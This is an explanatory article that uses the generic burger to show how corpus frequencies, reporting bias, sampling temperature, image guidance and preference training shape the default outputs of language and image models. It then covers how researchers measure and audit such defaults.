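# Bias in training data and the defaults of language and image models: the case of the generic hamburger

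## What a default is, and what a generic burger shows

Generative AI models produce text or pictures in response to a written prompt. Most prompts are short, and the resulting recipe, story or picture contains far more detail than the person typed. A default is a detail that the model supplies when the prompt leaves it open. A prompt is underspecified when it leaves open a detail that the output must settle. Models learn most of their defaults from a training corpus, a large collection of text or of images with captions. The defaults therefore partly reflect who wrote the text, who took the pictures and what those people thought worth mentioning.

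"A burger" is an underspecified prompt. A text-to-image model, which produces a picture from a written prompt, has to fill in the patty's colour and texture, whether there is a bun, whether the bun has seeds, and which fillings show at the sides. It also has to include a setting, such as a diner's plate or a paper wrapper with a chain's logo. A language model asked for a burger recipe has to fill in different details. The recipe has to specify the type of meat or bean in the patty, which a picture can leave unclear, but it can omit the setting.

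Other short prompts work the same way. *Draw and Tell* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that a prompt naming a single object leaves the setting, style and composition to the generator. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) used a language model to write prompts with deliberate gaps, to study how image models fill them. Its examples of details to leave out include gender, age, hair colour, background, viewpoint and time of day.

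The burger is an illustration. Anyone can list the details that a request for a burger leaves open, but finding out which details a given model usually supplies, and how often, requires counting them across its outputs.

### How a model fills the gaps

A language model learns by prediction. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, software runs through the corpus and at each point has the model assign a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. Written out, training lowers the average of

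−log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the token at position t and the earlier tokens are its context. The quantity is small when the model gave the actual next token a high probability. Nobody has to label the text for this: an explainer in The Conversation describes models picking up the patterns of language from unlabelled text. To write, the model computes the probabilities that follow from the prompt, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If burger recipes in the corpus mostly continue "500 g of minced" with "beef", then "beef" is the likely next word, whether or not the person asking eats it. Post-training, which means later training on instructions, human preferences or checked answers, shifts the probabilities again.

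Many image generators are diffusion models. Developers add random noise to a captioned image and train the model to estimate that noise from the noisy image and the caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, using the user's prompt in place of the caption. The model learns to associate the word "burger" with a sesame bun through co-occurrence, which is how often a word and a visual feature (or two words) appear together in the corpus. In an example from Victoria Turk's reporting for Rest of World, quoted in FlowingData's *national identity stereotypes through generative ai* (2024), a system may learn to associate footballs with a green field, and so draw them on grass. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so a single beef burger is weak evidence of a default, which appears as a tendency across many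 pictures from the same prompt.

Some systems fill in missing details as text before generating an image. The instructions for *Lens* (2026), an image system, allow a rewriting model to add "reasonable visual details" when they make the image more concrete. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant can first ask the user questions, then must fill any important gap that remains with "the most likely choice". For a burger, that choice depends a good deal on where the customer is.

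### One word, different defaults

Angus Grieve-Smith's *Default assumptions about sesame seeds* and a companion post on tea, both from 2014, examine how people acquire defaults of this kind. Grieve-Smith once ordered "tea" in a pizza parlour in Oxford, Mississippi, as an experiment, and the waitress brought a large glass of unsweetened iced tea. In Greenville, North Carolina, the same order always produced sweet tea. At an Indian or Nepalese restaurant in Queens, it will probably come with milk. Most Northerners would accept that iced tea is tea, and Southerners would accept a hot cup, but these communities differ about the centre of the category, the version people get when they don't specify.

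On this account, people build their defaults from experience, and consistent experience builds strong ones. Someone who orders tea a hundred times in North Carolina will get iced tea at least ninety-nine times. Burgers vary more. As a child, Grieve-Smith ordered a burger, was surprised to find pickles and onions in it, and learned to ask for a "plain burger". Grieve-Smith's son can count on getting a bun, but it may have sesame seeds.

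A model's training closely resembles this process, but people who move between communities learn that the default varies. A friend of Grieve-Smith's noticed that some flight attendants, who all seemed to have Southern accents, answered an order for tea with "Hot tea?" A model that answers a request for "a burger" straight away applies one community's default, or a blend of several, to everybody who asks.

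What people call a burger varies between countries. In *burgers and hot dogs* (2013), a post on the blog Separated by a Common Language, the linguist Lynne Murphy argues that the British word centres on the bread and the American word on the patty of ground meat. A whole chicken breast in a round bun is therefore a chicken burger in London and a chicken sandwich in Chicago. Several readers, including British ones, disputed the details in the comments, so the distinction is not sharp.

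McDonald's menu in India gives a firmer example. The chain sells neither beef nor pork there, according to Semafor's *McDonald’s releases protein-heavy burgers in India* (2025), and McDonald's India lists potatoes and peas among the contents of its McVeggie burger. An image model that puts a beef patty in every burger is drawing something that the world's best-known burger chain does not serve in a country of nearly 1.5 billion people. Yet even on a menu without beef, the company uses the name "McVeggie" to label the vegetable version.

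### What goes without saying

Linguists call a plain form such as "burger" unmarked when it covers the case people assume, and call a form such as "veggie burger" marked because speakers add something to name a departure from that case. *Hamburger semantics* (Oxford University Press, 2018) traces how "burger" became the unmarked form. Menus listed a "hamburger sandwich" as early as 1916, and by the 1930s people were leaving out "sandwich" and attaching "-burger" to the names of other foods. The added word can name a topping, as in "cheeseburger", where the patty is still beef, or what the patty is made of, as in "veal burger", where veal replaces the beef. A reader or a model has to have learned which default each added word overrides.

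The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* describes a theory of why this works. The linguist Stephen Levinson proposes that hearers rely on rules of thumb. They take a simple expression to mean the stereotypical case, and an odd wording as a sign that something about the case is odd. Murphy's reaction to the British word "beefburger" fits the second rule. The word sounds redundant to Americans, and slightly suspicious, since a seller who has to specify beef may have something to hide. A speaker can also cancel such defaults without contradiction, as in "I made burgers, with lentils."

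In Europe, it is legally unsettled how far the word "veggie" can cancel the meat implied by a product's name. An EU regulation that became law on 8 July 2026, according to the UK Government, reserves "meat" and 31 other terms for animal products. These terms include "steak" but not "burger", according to NOVA Consumer Lab's legal analysis, *The Naming of Meat Alternatives under EU Food Law*. From 19 August 2029, the restrictions will cover "plant-based steak", while "veggie burger" will remain lawful. That may change, as Bambridge-Sutton (2026) reported in *Terms including 'burger' and 'sausage' could be added to EU naming ban* that by late August 2026 new proposals aimed to add "burger" to the ban.

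People's habit of leaving out the obvious causes a problem for anything that learns from text. Margaret Mitchell, then a researcher at Google, illustrated this in a 2019 lecture, which Hoiem's *Data Bias and Fair ML* adapts for a university course. Mitchell shows a photograph of bananas in a shop and asks what people see. They mention bananas, stickers, bananas on shelves and bunches of bananas with stickers on them, but nobody says that the bananas are yellow. When the bananas in the picture are green, "green bananas" is among the first answers. Yellow is the prototype, the typical case that people have in mind, so they leave it out of the description.

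The general name for this is reporting bias, the gap between how often something occurs and how often people mention it. Hoiem's slides reproduce web-corpus word counts from a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme, in which "murdered" appears 2,834,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. If those counts reflected how often each act occurs, people would murder about four times as often as they breathe. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that news writers mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common.

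*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) traces the habit to ordinary rules of conversation. Speakers try to be informative and brief, so they skip what the listener already knows or does not need. People follow the same rules when they write the captions that image models learn from. A person who posts a photograph from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people in it. Collecting more captions does not fix these omissions, because the additional writers follow the same rules.

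*Is BERT Blind?* (2023) measured the effect on colour by searching 2.33 billion English captions from LAION, a public collection of web images, for the colour words that people put in front of common nouns. The most common colour word for "pear" was "yellow", although the reference data list pears as green.

Reporting bias does not affect every kind of model equally. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that it distorts how models trained only on text represent colour, and that training with images reduces the problem. Images help because a picture of a banana shows its colour even when the caption omits "yellow".

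The same reasoning suggests that an image corpus may strengthen the default for burgers. If people caption a beef burger "burger" and a chickpea one "veggie burger", the word "burger" alone will appear mostly with pictures of beef. A text corpus could strengthen or weaken the default, because people leave the beef out in conversation but have to list it in recipes. These are inferences by analogy with the banana, and confirming them would take a count of burger captions.

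### Defaults, stereotypes, errors and averages

Linguists have not agreed on a definition of "default". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common, predictable, salient and automatically retrieved meanings among the candidates. Andreotti (2022) offers some practical tests. Speakers can use "but" to introduce an exception to a default, so "Tammy is a cat but she has no tail" is fine, while "Tammy is a cat but she has a tail" is strange. They can also state a default with "should" but not "must", and can say "cats have a tail" but not "all cats have a tail". Meat in burgers passes the "but" test in most of the English-speaking world, where "it's a burger but there's no meat in it" sounds natural. These tests identify what speakers expect. For a model, the nearest equivalent is what it produces over repeated attempts when the prompt doesn't specify the feature.

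A stereotype, unlike a default, is a fixed and overgeneralised belief about a group of people. Sesame seeds on a bun are a default but not a stereotype. A stereotype also need not be any particular model's default. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 4,705 stereotypes that earlier researchers had collected, wrote prompts that left the stereotyped detail open, and had the image model Qwen-Image draw them. Only about a third of the sets of pictures leaned towards the stereotype. The true share could be higher, since some attributes, such as sexual orientation, are hard to see in a picture.

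A default is different from a factual error. A model makes a mistake if it shows bacon when asked for a veggie burger, but a beef burger matches a request for a burger. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) also distinguishes misrendering a requested detail from adding an unrequested one, but it calls the second "attribute hallucination" and formally defines it to cover any attribute that the prompt does not imply. That definition is too broad to be much use as a criticism, because every picture of a wedding cake gives the cake some colour. The paper's example of a model that may always make the cake white, tall and tiered shows the problem better.

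Unlike an average, a default can leave out a minority entirely. Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes* describes a test in which the pictures showed flight attendants only as women and software developers only as men. In the United States, about three in five flight attendants and one in five developers are women. Because of reporting bias, a default may not even match the real majority.

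### From burgers to doctors

Representational harm is harm a system does by how it depicts a group or by leaving the group out. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, complain that researchers use "harm" both for what a system does and for what follows from it. They treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as things a system does, and reserve "harm" for the effects, which include further entrenching a social hierarchy that gives some people more power, status or opportunity than others. They wrote the framework for systems that produce language, but it also applies fairly well to pictures.

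By this measure, a picture of a football on grass harms nobody, and it is usually accurate too. A beef burger drawn for a user in Delhi may be unwelcome, and it doesn't match what the local McDonald's sells, but one such picture has very little effect on any hierarchy. Thousands of answers that treat one country's food as everyone's come closer to erasure, which Corvi and colleagues define as a failure to recognise differences that matter socially. An accurate default can still do harm. Four in five American developers are men, so a picture of a male developer is usually accurate, but a series of pictures showing only men leaves women out of the profession entirely.

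The most familiar default about people is that a doctor is a man, and it is older than any image model. Mitchell's lecture includes a riddle in which a man and his son arrive at a hospital after an accident, and the doctor looks at the boy and refuses to operate because "he's my son". When Wapman and Belle of Boston University gave test subjects the riddle, most of them, including women and self-described feminists, overlooked the possibility that the doctor was the boy's mother. As with "burger", people assume the default when they hear the word "doctor" alone, and they add a marker for the exception, as in "woman doctor".

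*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* gives an example of a model's default, in which the prompt "a doctor" may consistently produce a man in a white coat, but it does not count how often this happens. The coat and the man both appear because they occur together with the word in the corpus, and training treats a well-predicted coat and a well-predicted gender alike. Recognizing that the gender matters more requires knowing what the picture means to people.

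## How frequent patterns in data become default outputs

Training by prediction turns the frequencies in a corpus into probabilities. The output also depends on how the software picks from those probabilities and on any further training, and these steps often favour whatever was already common. As an invented example, suppose that a corpus contains 1,000 descriptions of burgers, of which 900 are beef, 60 chicken, 30 plant-based and 10 some other kind.

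### Why a model learns the shares

Imagine that every description names the patty in a single token after the same opening words. Over the 1,000 descriptions, the average of −log p that training lowers is then

−(0.90 log p(beef) + 0.06 log p(chicken) + 0.03 log p(plant-based) + 0.01 log p(other)).

With natural logarithms, an even split of 25% each gives a loss of 1.39. Probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%, which match the shares in the corpus, give 0.41, the lowest possible loss. Putting 99% on beef and dividing the last 1% among the other kinds in proportion gives 0.56, because the slightly lower loss on the 900 beef burgers does not make up for the much higher loss on the other 100. Statisticians call the excess over the 0.41 minimum the KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero only when the model's probabilities match the corpus shares.

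Prediction training therefore doesn't exaggerate the majority by itself. A model that learned these shares exactly and sampled from them would write about 30 plant-based recipes in every thousand. Real models only approximate the shares, which also change with context because the passages about "a burger in Delhi" differ from those about "a burger".

### Temperature

The main control over how varied a language model's text will be is the sampling temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

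new p(i) = p(i)^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p(j)^(1/T) over all options j).

At T = 1 the shares stay the same. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the burger shares become 0.81, 0.0036, 0.0009 and 0.0001 before rescaling. They add up to 0.8146, so beef's new share is 0.81 ÷ 0.8146, or about 99.4%. As T approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely option, which engineers call greedy decoding.

| Patty | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Greedy |
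|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 90% | 99.4% | 64.7% | 100% |
| Chicken | 6% | 0.44% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Plant-based | 3% | 0.11% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Other | 1% | 0.01% | 6.8% | 0% |

Halving the temperature reduces the plant-based burgers from 30 in a thousand to about one. Developers have a good reason to lower it. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that sampling from the full range occasionally picks a very unlikely token and can produce degenerate text. Another remedy is top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a threshold. Beef alone reaches a threshold of 0.9, so top-p sampling excludes plant-based burgers along with the nonsense it is meant to remove.

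Temperature acts on tokens, not on finished answers, so real outputs may not follow this arithmetic closely. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had models write stories about people in 60 occupations. With Qwen, an ordinary left-to-right language model, switching from T = 1 to greedy decoding raised the share of female protagonists only from 78.6% to 81.7%. These figures pool all the occupations, so they could hide larger shifts towards women in some and towards men in others.

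Che and colleagues mainly studied diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. In one such model, LLaDA, the standard software draws a word for every blank and keeps the words with the highest probabilities. If it draws the less likely of two pronouns, it will probably discard that pronoun and draw again later. They estimate that this multiplies the odds of the likelier option by about 2.3, enough to lower the other option's probability from 40% to 22%. Raising the temperature barely helps, because the software still discards unlikely draws.

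Che and colleagues found that LLaDA put 66% of its probability on a story's manager being a woman, but only 21% of the stories had a female manager. Favouring the likelier option cannot explain this, because it would have produced more women. The order of writing also matters. The software fills in the highest-confidence words first, and these tend to build a context that suits a man before any pronoun appears. To test this, Che and colleagues took partly written stories about occupations for which the model had no strong leaning and completed them all in random order. Stories begun in order of confidence ended with 69% male protagonists, against 49% for those begun in random order. Here a large part of the default comes from the sampling software rather than the probabilities the model learned.

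### Guidance in image generators

Diffusion image generators have a comparable control, the guidance scale w. At each denoising step the model estimates the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the software combines the two:

guided estimate = empty-prompt estimate + w × (prompted estimate − empty-prompt estimate).

At w = 1, the result is the prompted estimate. Larger values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes, so the picture fits the prompt better. The default w is 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2.

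Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give an idealised account of the result, in which the probability of a picture x becomes proportional to p(x) × p(prompt | x)^w. Here p(x) is the picture's probability when there is no prompt. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as

p(x | prompt)^w × p(x)^(1−w).

If the four kinds of burger are equally common in unprompted pictures, the second factor is the same for all of them. Setting w = 2 then squares the learned shares, as T = 0.5 did, and beef rises to 99.4%. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes guidance as a sharpening that concentrates on the dominant kinds of picture and suppresses the rarer ones.

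Unprompted pictures are unlikely to be so balanced, however. If 90% of the burgers in them were beef, guidance would not change the shares. If 95% were, setting w = 2 would lower the beef share from 90% to 81%. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the model's prompted and unprompted outputs, so it does not always increase the majority's share.

Experiments with gender support this. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures of people in 25 occupations at low and high guidance. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the pictured share of an occupation's real-world majority gender in 96% of the cases where that majority was male, but in only 40% of those where it was female. The break-even point was about 63% women. Below it, stronger guidance reduced the share of women, even in occupations that started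 with a slight female majority. The paper attributes this to the model's unprompted pictures, which lean female, so an occupation pictured as 55% female leans male by comparison. Shifting the empty prompt towards men moved the break-even point to 50%, as this explanation predicts.

### When word counts point the wrong way

So far every description has included the patty type. With reporting bias, some descriptions omit it, and the rarer patty can even be mentioned more often than the common one. In another invented example, 90 of 100 burgers are beef and 10 are plant-based. Writers mention "beef" for 5% of the beef burgers, or 4.5 mentions on average, and "plant-based" for 95% of the plant-based ones, or 9.5 mentions. About 68% of the labelled mentions (9.5 of 14) are plant-based, although only 10% of the burgers are.

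The remaining 86 descriptions just say "burger", and 85.5 refer to beef. The bare word therefore means beef about 99.4% of the time, which is higher than beef's share of all the burgers. An image model would learn that default from the pictures, but a text model that relied only on the words beside "burger" would learn to treat most patties as plant-based.

If beef burgers outnumber plant-based ones nine to one, plant-based burgers still make up most of the labelled mentions when writers label them at more than nine times the rate of beef burgers. In recipes, which name both kinds, 90% of the labelled mentions are beef. Some evidence suggests that people do label this unevenly. *The World of an Octopus* counted colour words in text and found that writers mention colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several. Labelling rates can also change. Kamath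 and colleagues found that the instructions given to caption writers affect how much of the usually missing information they include.

Large models do not rely only on neighbouring words. Earlier studies found that smaller text models such as GPT-2 amplify reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked the much larger GPT-3 and PaLM for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. A raw word count is therefore a poor guide to what a large model has learned about burgers.

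### Preference training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict their judgements as a numerical reward. Further training then maximises

average reward − β × (KL divergence of the new model from the old one).

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model, and β sets its strength. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analyse the exact solution:

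new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β).

Suppose β = 1 and raters score beef recipes one point above all the others. Multiplying beef's 0.90 by e, about 2.72, gives 2.45, while the other kinds keep their total of 0.10. After rescaling, beef has about 96%. With β = 0.1 and the same one-point advantage, only about one burger in 200,000 would not be beef. Real settings can be more extreme. GX-Chen and colleagues call β = 0.001 commonly used, and at that value a reward gap of 0.1 between two equally likely outputs makes one about 10⁴³ times more likely than the other.

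Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that removing the KL penalty makes the model's output distribution collapse. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) derives the same limit for image generators, which converge on the single picture with the highest reward. That picture need not be the most common one in the training data, so a generator asked for a burger could produce only lentil burgers if raters preferred them strongly enough.

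If raters don't care about the patty, preference training can preserve a default that nobody chose or noticed. Two outputs that earn equal rewards keep the same relative odds at any value of β, so beef stays thirty times as likely as plant-based.

Preference training can also strengthen a default without any rater preferring beef as such. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that people prefer text that feels typical. They found that when raters had scored two responses as equally correct, they tended to judge the more predictable one more helpful, based on 6,874 such pairs. If the reward contains a typicality bonus of α × log(old probability), the formula raises every old probability to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, the exponent is 2 and beef's probability again rises to 99.4%, the same effect as permanently halving the temperature. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode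 Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that preference training has reduced the variety of models' outputs.

### Model outputs in later training data

People publish recipes and pictures that models have made, and the next training corpus may include them. Developers also generate training data deliberately, and Kim and colleagues mention that guidance is widely used for this. If guidance skews one model's pictures, another model trained on them could learn the same skew.

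How far such a loop would go depends on how much of each new corpus comes from the model. If the next corpus consisted entirely of burger descriptions sampled at T = 0.5, 99.4% of them would be beef, rising to 99.998% in the one after that. If people still wrote half of each new corpus, with beef at the original 90%, the overall beef share would rise to 94.7% in the first new corpus and level off at about 94.9%. At T = 1, the beef share would not drift steadily upwards, but a rare kind could still vanish by chance. A sample of 100 descriptions has a 37% chance of containing none of the kind that makes up 1%.

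Repeated preference training compounds in a similar way. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds, each starting from the result of the last, have the same solution as a single round with β divided by k. With β = 1 and a one-point advantage, beef would go from 90% to 96%, then 98.5%, then 99.4%. A similar loop occurs on a small scale in self-distillation, where a model learns from its own outputs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds that one form of this training makes outputs less varied. These results don't measure how much the growing amount of machine-made text on the web has changed the defaults of later models. That effect depends on how much of the text developers filter out.

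### Resnik's argument that harmful bias is inevitable

In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2025) argues that harmful bias is inevitable in language models as currently designed. Resnik uses "bias" for any leaning that exists before a system processes a particular case. Such leanings are often harmless or useful, but they become harmful when they rest on information that social norms rule out, such as a person's gender in a hiring decision.

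Resnik starts from the definition of a language model as a probability distribution built to match the distribution of human text. Developers measure a model's quality by how well it matches. Because what people write depends on what they know and believe, Resnik thinks it would be "shocking" if a model that predicts text this well had not captured important parts of that hidden structure. The structure includes racial and gender stereotypes as well as grammar and everyday physics.

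The argument depends mostly on the next premise, that word patterns alone don't show which associations are acceptable to use. Resnik's example is the word "nurse". Being a healthcare worker is part of the word's meaning. A nurse is also likely to wear blue at work, which merely happens to be true at present, and relying on it offends nobody. It also happens to be true that a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but a guest who assumed that a woman in a dress was likelier to be a nurse than a man in a suit would be behaving badly, even if the statistics supported the assumption. In a corpus, "nurse" often appears near "hospital" because of its meaning and near "she" because of how society currently divides up jobs. Prediction training rewards a model for learning both associations.

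Finally, Resnik holds that later training cannot reliably remove unwanted associations, because models connect words through long chains of indirect links. *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae seldom appear together, but each appears with "outnumbered", which is enough to relate them. Cutting one link between "nurse" and "she" may therefore leave many others. In RLHF, the raters also have biases, and norms can change faster than developers release models. RLHF also penalizes the new model for departing from the old one, which pulls it back towards the old model's stereotypes. Resnik cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models described African Americans positively when asked directly but still showed prejudice against their dialect.

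A model's associations don't have to determine its outputs. The penalty discourages change but doesn't prevent it. With β = 1, a bonus of 3.4 points (the logarithm of 30) would make plant-based burgers as common as beef, and a larger one would make them more common. GX-Chen and colleagues propose calculating such bonuses automatically, so that every output above a quality threshold becomes equally likely. If all four kinds of burger passed, each would get 25%. Prompts can also change the outputs. Zhang and colleagues report that asking for a US state produced California 95% of the time, while asking for several answers with their probabilities came close to the states' frequencies in a training corpus. Che and colleagues changed only the sampling, choosing the protagonist's gender at random before generating the rest of the story, and came within 1.4 percentage points of an even split. The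 model didn't have to distinguish a definition from a stereotype in any of these cases, because people made that judgement when they picked the target or wrote the prompt.

This answers Resnik only for details that someone has thought to control. Che and colleagues could balance gender because they had specified it in advance. Any association that no rater notices and no developer targets keeps the same odds, as the formula predicts. Resnik expects the search for these remaining associations to become an endless game of "whack-a-mole".

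The premise about word patterns is uncertain. People write "she's a nurse but she hates hospitals" and rarely "she's a nurse but she works in healthcare", so a corpus contains some evidence of which properties belong to a word's meaning. It also contains a lot of writing about stereotypes and why they are unfair. Resnik acknowledges having no proof that models fail to pick up these distinctions, but doesn't accept good answers to direct questions as evidence that they succeed, because a model can answer well and still be biased. Hofmann's result makes that caution reasonable. Testing the premise therefore requires looking inside the models or finding indirect tests like Hofmann's.

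Resnik also accepts that the conclusion could change if developers chose training text more selectively or added evidence other than text. The argument is persuasive about pre-training, which will reproduce a stereotype as readily as a definition when both improve prediction, but it does not show that any particular stereotype must remain in a finished system's output.

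## How defaults are measured

The most direct way to find out which associations remain in a finished system's output is to send the system one underspecified prompt many times, sort the outputs into categories and count them. Researchers call the sorting "coding", and a person or another model can do it. Other methods compare a model's default output with its output for more specific prompts, or examine a language model's probabilities without generating any text. These methods measure different things, and their results often disagree.

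### Counting repeated outputs

Suppose an auditor makes 200 pictures from the prompt "a burger", with different starting noise each time, and a coder labels the patty beef in 188 of them, chicken in 8 and plant-based in 4. (These figures are invented, as are those in the other burger calculations below.) Beef's share is 94%, but another 200 pictures would probably give a slightly different figure, so the auditor also needs an interval. The Wilson interval for a share p among n outputs is

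(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 89.8% to 96.5%. Over many audits, about 95% of such intervals would contain the model's true share.

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails near 100%, where strong defaults lie. If all 200 patties were beef, it would give an interval of zero width, while Wilson's would run from 98.1% to 100%. Wilson's interval is much wider for small samples. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used 20 pictures for each combination of model, object and prompt, and reported 852 cases in which a feature such as colour was the same in all 20. The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 starts at 84%, so any one of those cases could be a strong tendency with exceptions.

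Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, automated the whole procedure. For each object, a language model writes three ordinary prompts and three odd ones, such as "a cookie in a volcano crater", which leave the features of interest open. It also writes questions ("What is the shape of the cookie?") and a list of possible answers. The image model makes 100 pictures per prompt, and a model that can read images answers the questions. The odd prompts show whether a default holds outside its usual setting. The final score is the normalised entropy,

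−Σ p(i) log₂ p(i) ÷ log₂ k,

where p(i) is the share of answer i and k is the number of possible answers. It is 0 when every picture has the same answer and 1 when all the answers are equally common. One model drew 98% of its cookies round, which Rassin and colleagues call "default behavior".

The burger audit scores 0.19 when the list of patties is beef, chicken, plant-based and other, but the same pictures score 0.33 when the list is only "beef" and "not beef". Scores are therefore comparable only between audits that use the same list.

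A low score also does not show whether the model is unable to draw anything else or simply does not do so unless asked. *DIMCIM* (2025) distinguishes these cases by comparing generic prompts with prompts that request a feature. It found that image models easily draw some uncommon features on request but leave them out by default.

### Whether a coder can see beef

The Wilson interval covers only the luck of the draw, and the coder may also be wrong. Let h be the share of beef patties that the coder labels beef, and f the share of other patties that it also labels beef. Then

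true share = (labelled share − f) ÷ (h − f).

If the coder recognises every beef patty but also labels half of the other patties as beef, a labelled share of 94% means a true share of 88%. If it labels 80% of the other patties as beef, the true share is 70%. Both true shares lie outside the interval.

Researchers usually check an automatic coder against human labels. Rassin and colleagues had three people label each of 1,000 pictures, and their coder matched the majority 90.2% of the time. Choi and colleagues found 92.3% agreement on 1,040 labels, and two other coding models gave similar patterns of bias. These results are good evidence that automatic coding is reliable for features such as colour and shape.

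Agreement between a person and a model would be weaker evidence for patties. Many plant-based patties look like beef, and both may call a brown patty beef because that is what "burger" normally means. They would then agree without either having identified the meat, and a generated picture has no ingredients to check. One remedy is to test the coder on photographs of real burgers with known contents. If it can't tell the patties apart, the auditor should report 188 brown minced patties and drop the word "beef". Recipes avoid this problem because they list their ingredients.

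Audits also need to account for pictures that don't follow the prompt. In the check by Rassin and colleagues, 115 of the 1,000 pictures fitted none of the listed answers, and in 92 of those the image model had left out the object. Their method discards such pictures. Choi and colleagues asked for one product and no people, but Stable Diffusion XL broke those conditions in 56.4% of its pictures, often by drawing several products. This made its output look more varied than it was. A picture of a menu with six different burgers would have the same effect in the burger audit.

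### The choice of reference distribution

To judge whether a model is skewed, an auditor needs a reference distribution, which is the mix of outcomes to compare the outputs with. Without one, a figure of 94% doesn't show skew, even if every output was coded correctly. The table gives some invented reference distributions.

| Reference distribution | Beef share | Verdict on an output of 94% |
|---|---|---|
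| Training corpus | 90% | Just inside the interval, so no clear amplification |
| World burger sales | 75% | 19 points too much beef |
| Sales in a country where beef is usual | 95% | A good match |
| Sales in a country where beef is rare | 5% | 89 points too much beef |
| Equal shares for four kinds | 25% | 69 points too much beef |

The right reference depends on the question. The corpus is the right reference for measuring amplification, which means that a pattern is stronger in the outputs than in the training data. This audit's sample is too small to show whether amplification occurred. With 400 pictures and the same 94%, the interval would run from 91.2% to 95.9% and exclude the corpus share. World sales are useful for checking whether the pictures resemble the burgers people buy, though the countries that eat the most burgers count the most. One country's sales are more relevant to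 a user who lives there. Equal shares suit a designer who wants to see a range of options, but hardly anyone would call them accurate.

Rassin and colleagues describe their entropy score as needing no reference. It reaches 1 only when all the answers are equally common, however, so in practice it measures closeness to equal shares. They also tried a version that compares the pictures with the web-image collection LAION, using the total variation distance:

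½ × Σ |output share − reference share|.

The distance between a model's outputs and a reference is the fraction of outputs that would have to change category to match the reference. In the burger audit, the distance from the corpus is 0.04.

### Comparing a default with more specific prompts

An auditor can avoid choosing an outside reference by comparing a model with itself. Choi and colleagues gave image models a base prompt such as "car" and then versions such as "car for women" or "car for elderly people". Their Base vs. Demographic Divergence Score is the average, over all the coded features, of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base shares P and the shares Q for the named group:

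JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P from M) + ½ KL(Q from M),

where KL is the divergence introduced earlier and M is the even mixture of P and Q. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. A low score means that the default resembles what the model draws for that group. The paper's defaults came out closest to the pictures for middle-aged and white people.

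The same calculation works for places. Suppose that "a burger in the United States" gives 96% beef, 3% chicken and 1% plant-based, and "a burger in India" gives 10%, 40% and 50%. The divergence from plain "a burger" is about 0.002 for the United States and 0.60 for India, so the model's generic burger is an American one. The score compares outputs only with other outputs, so this would hold even if the model's output for India were quite wrong about Indian burgers.

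Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, summarise such comparisons in a single number. A language model proposes details that a prompt might leave open and writes a specific version of the prompt for each alternative. For each version, the method lists what appears in the pictures and compares how often each item appears there and in the default pictures. The overlap is the sum of the smaller frequencies divided by the sum of the larger ones. The bias score is the mean absolute deviation of these overlaps, scaled so that 1 is the most uneven result possible. If the generic burger had an overlap of 0.9 with the American pictures and 0.3 with the Indian ones, the score would be 0.6. Equal overlaps would score 0.

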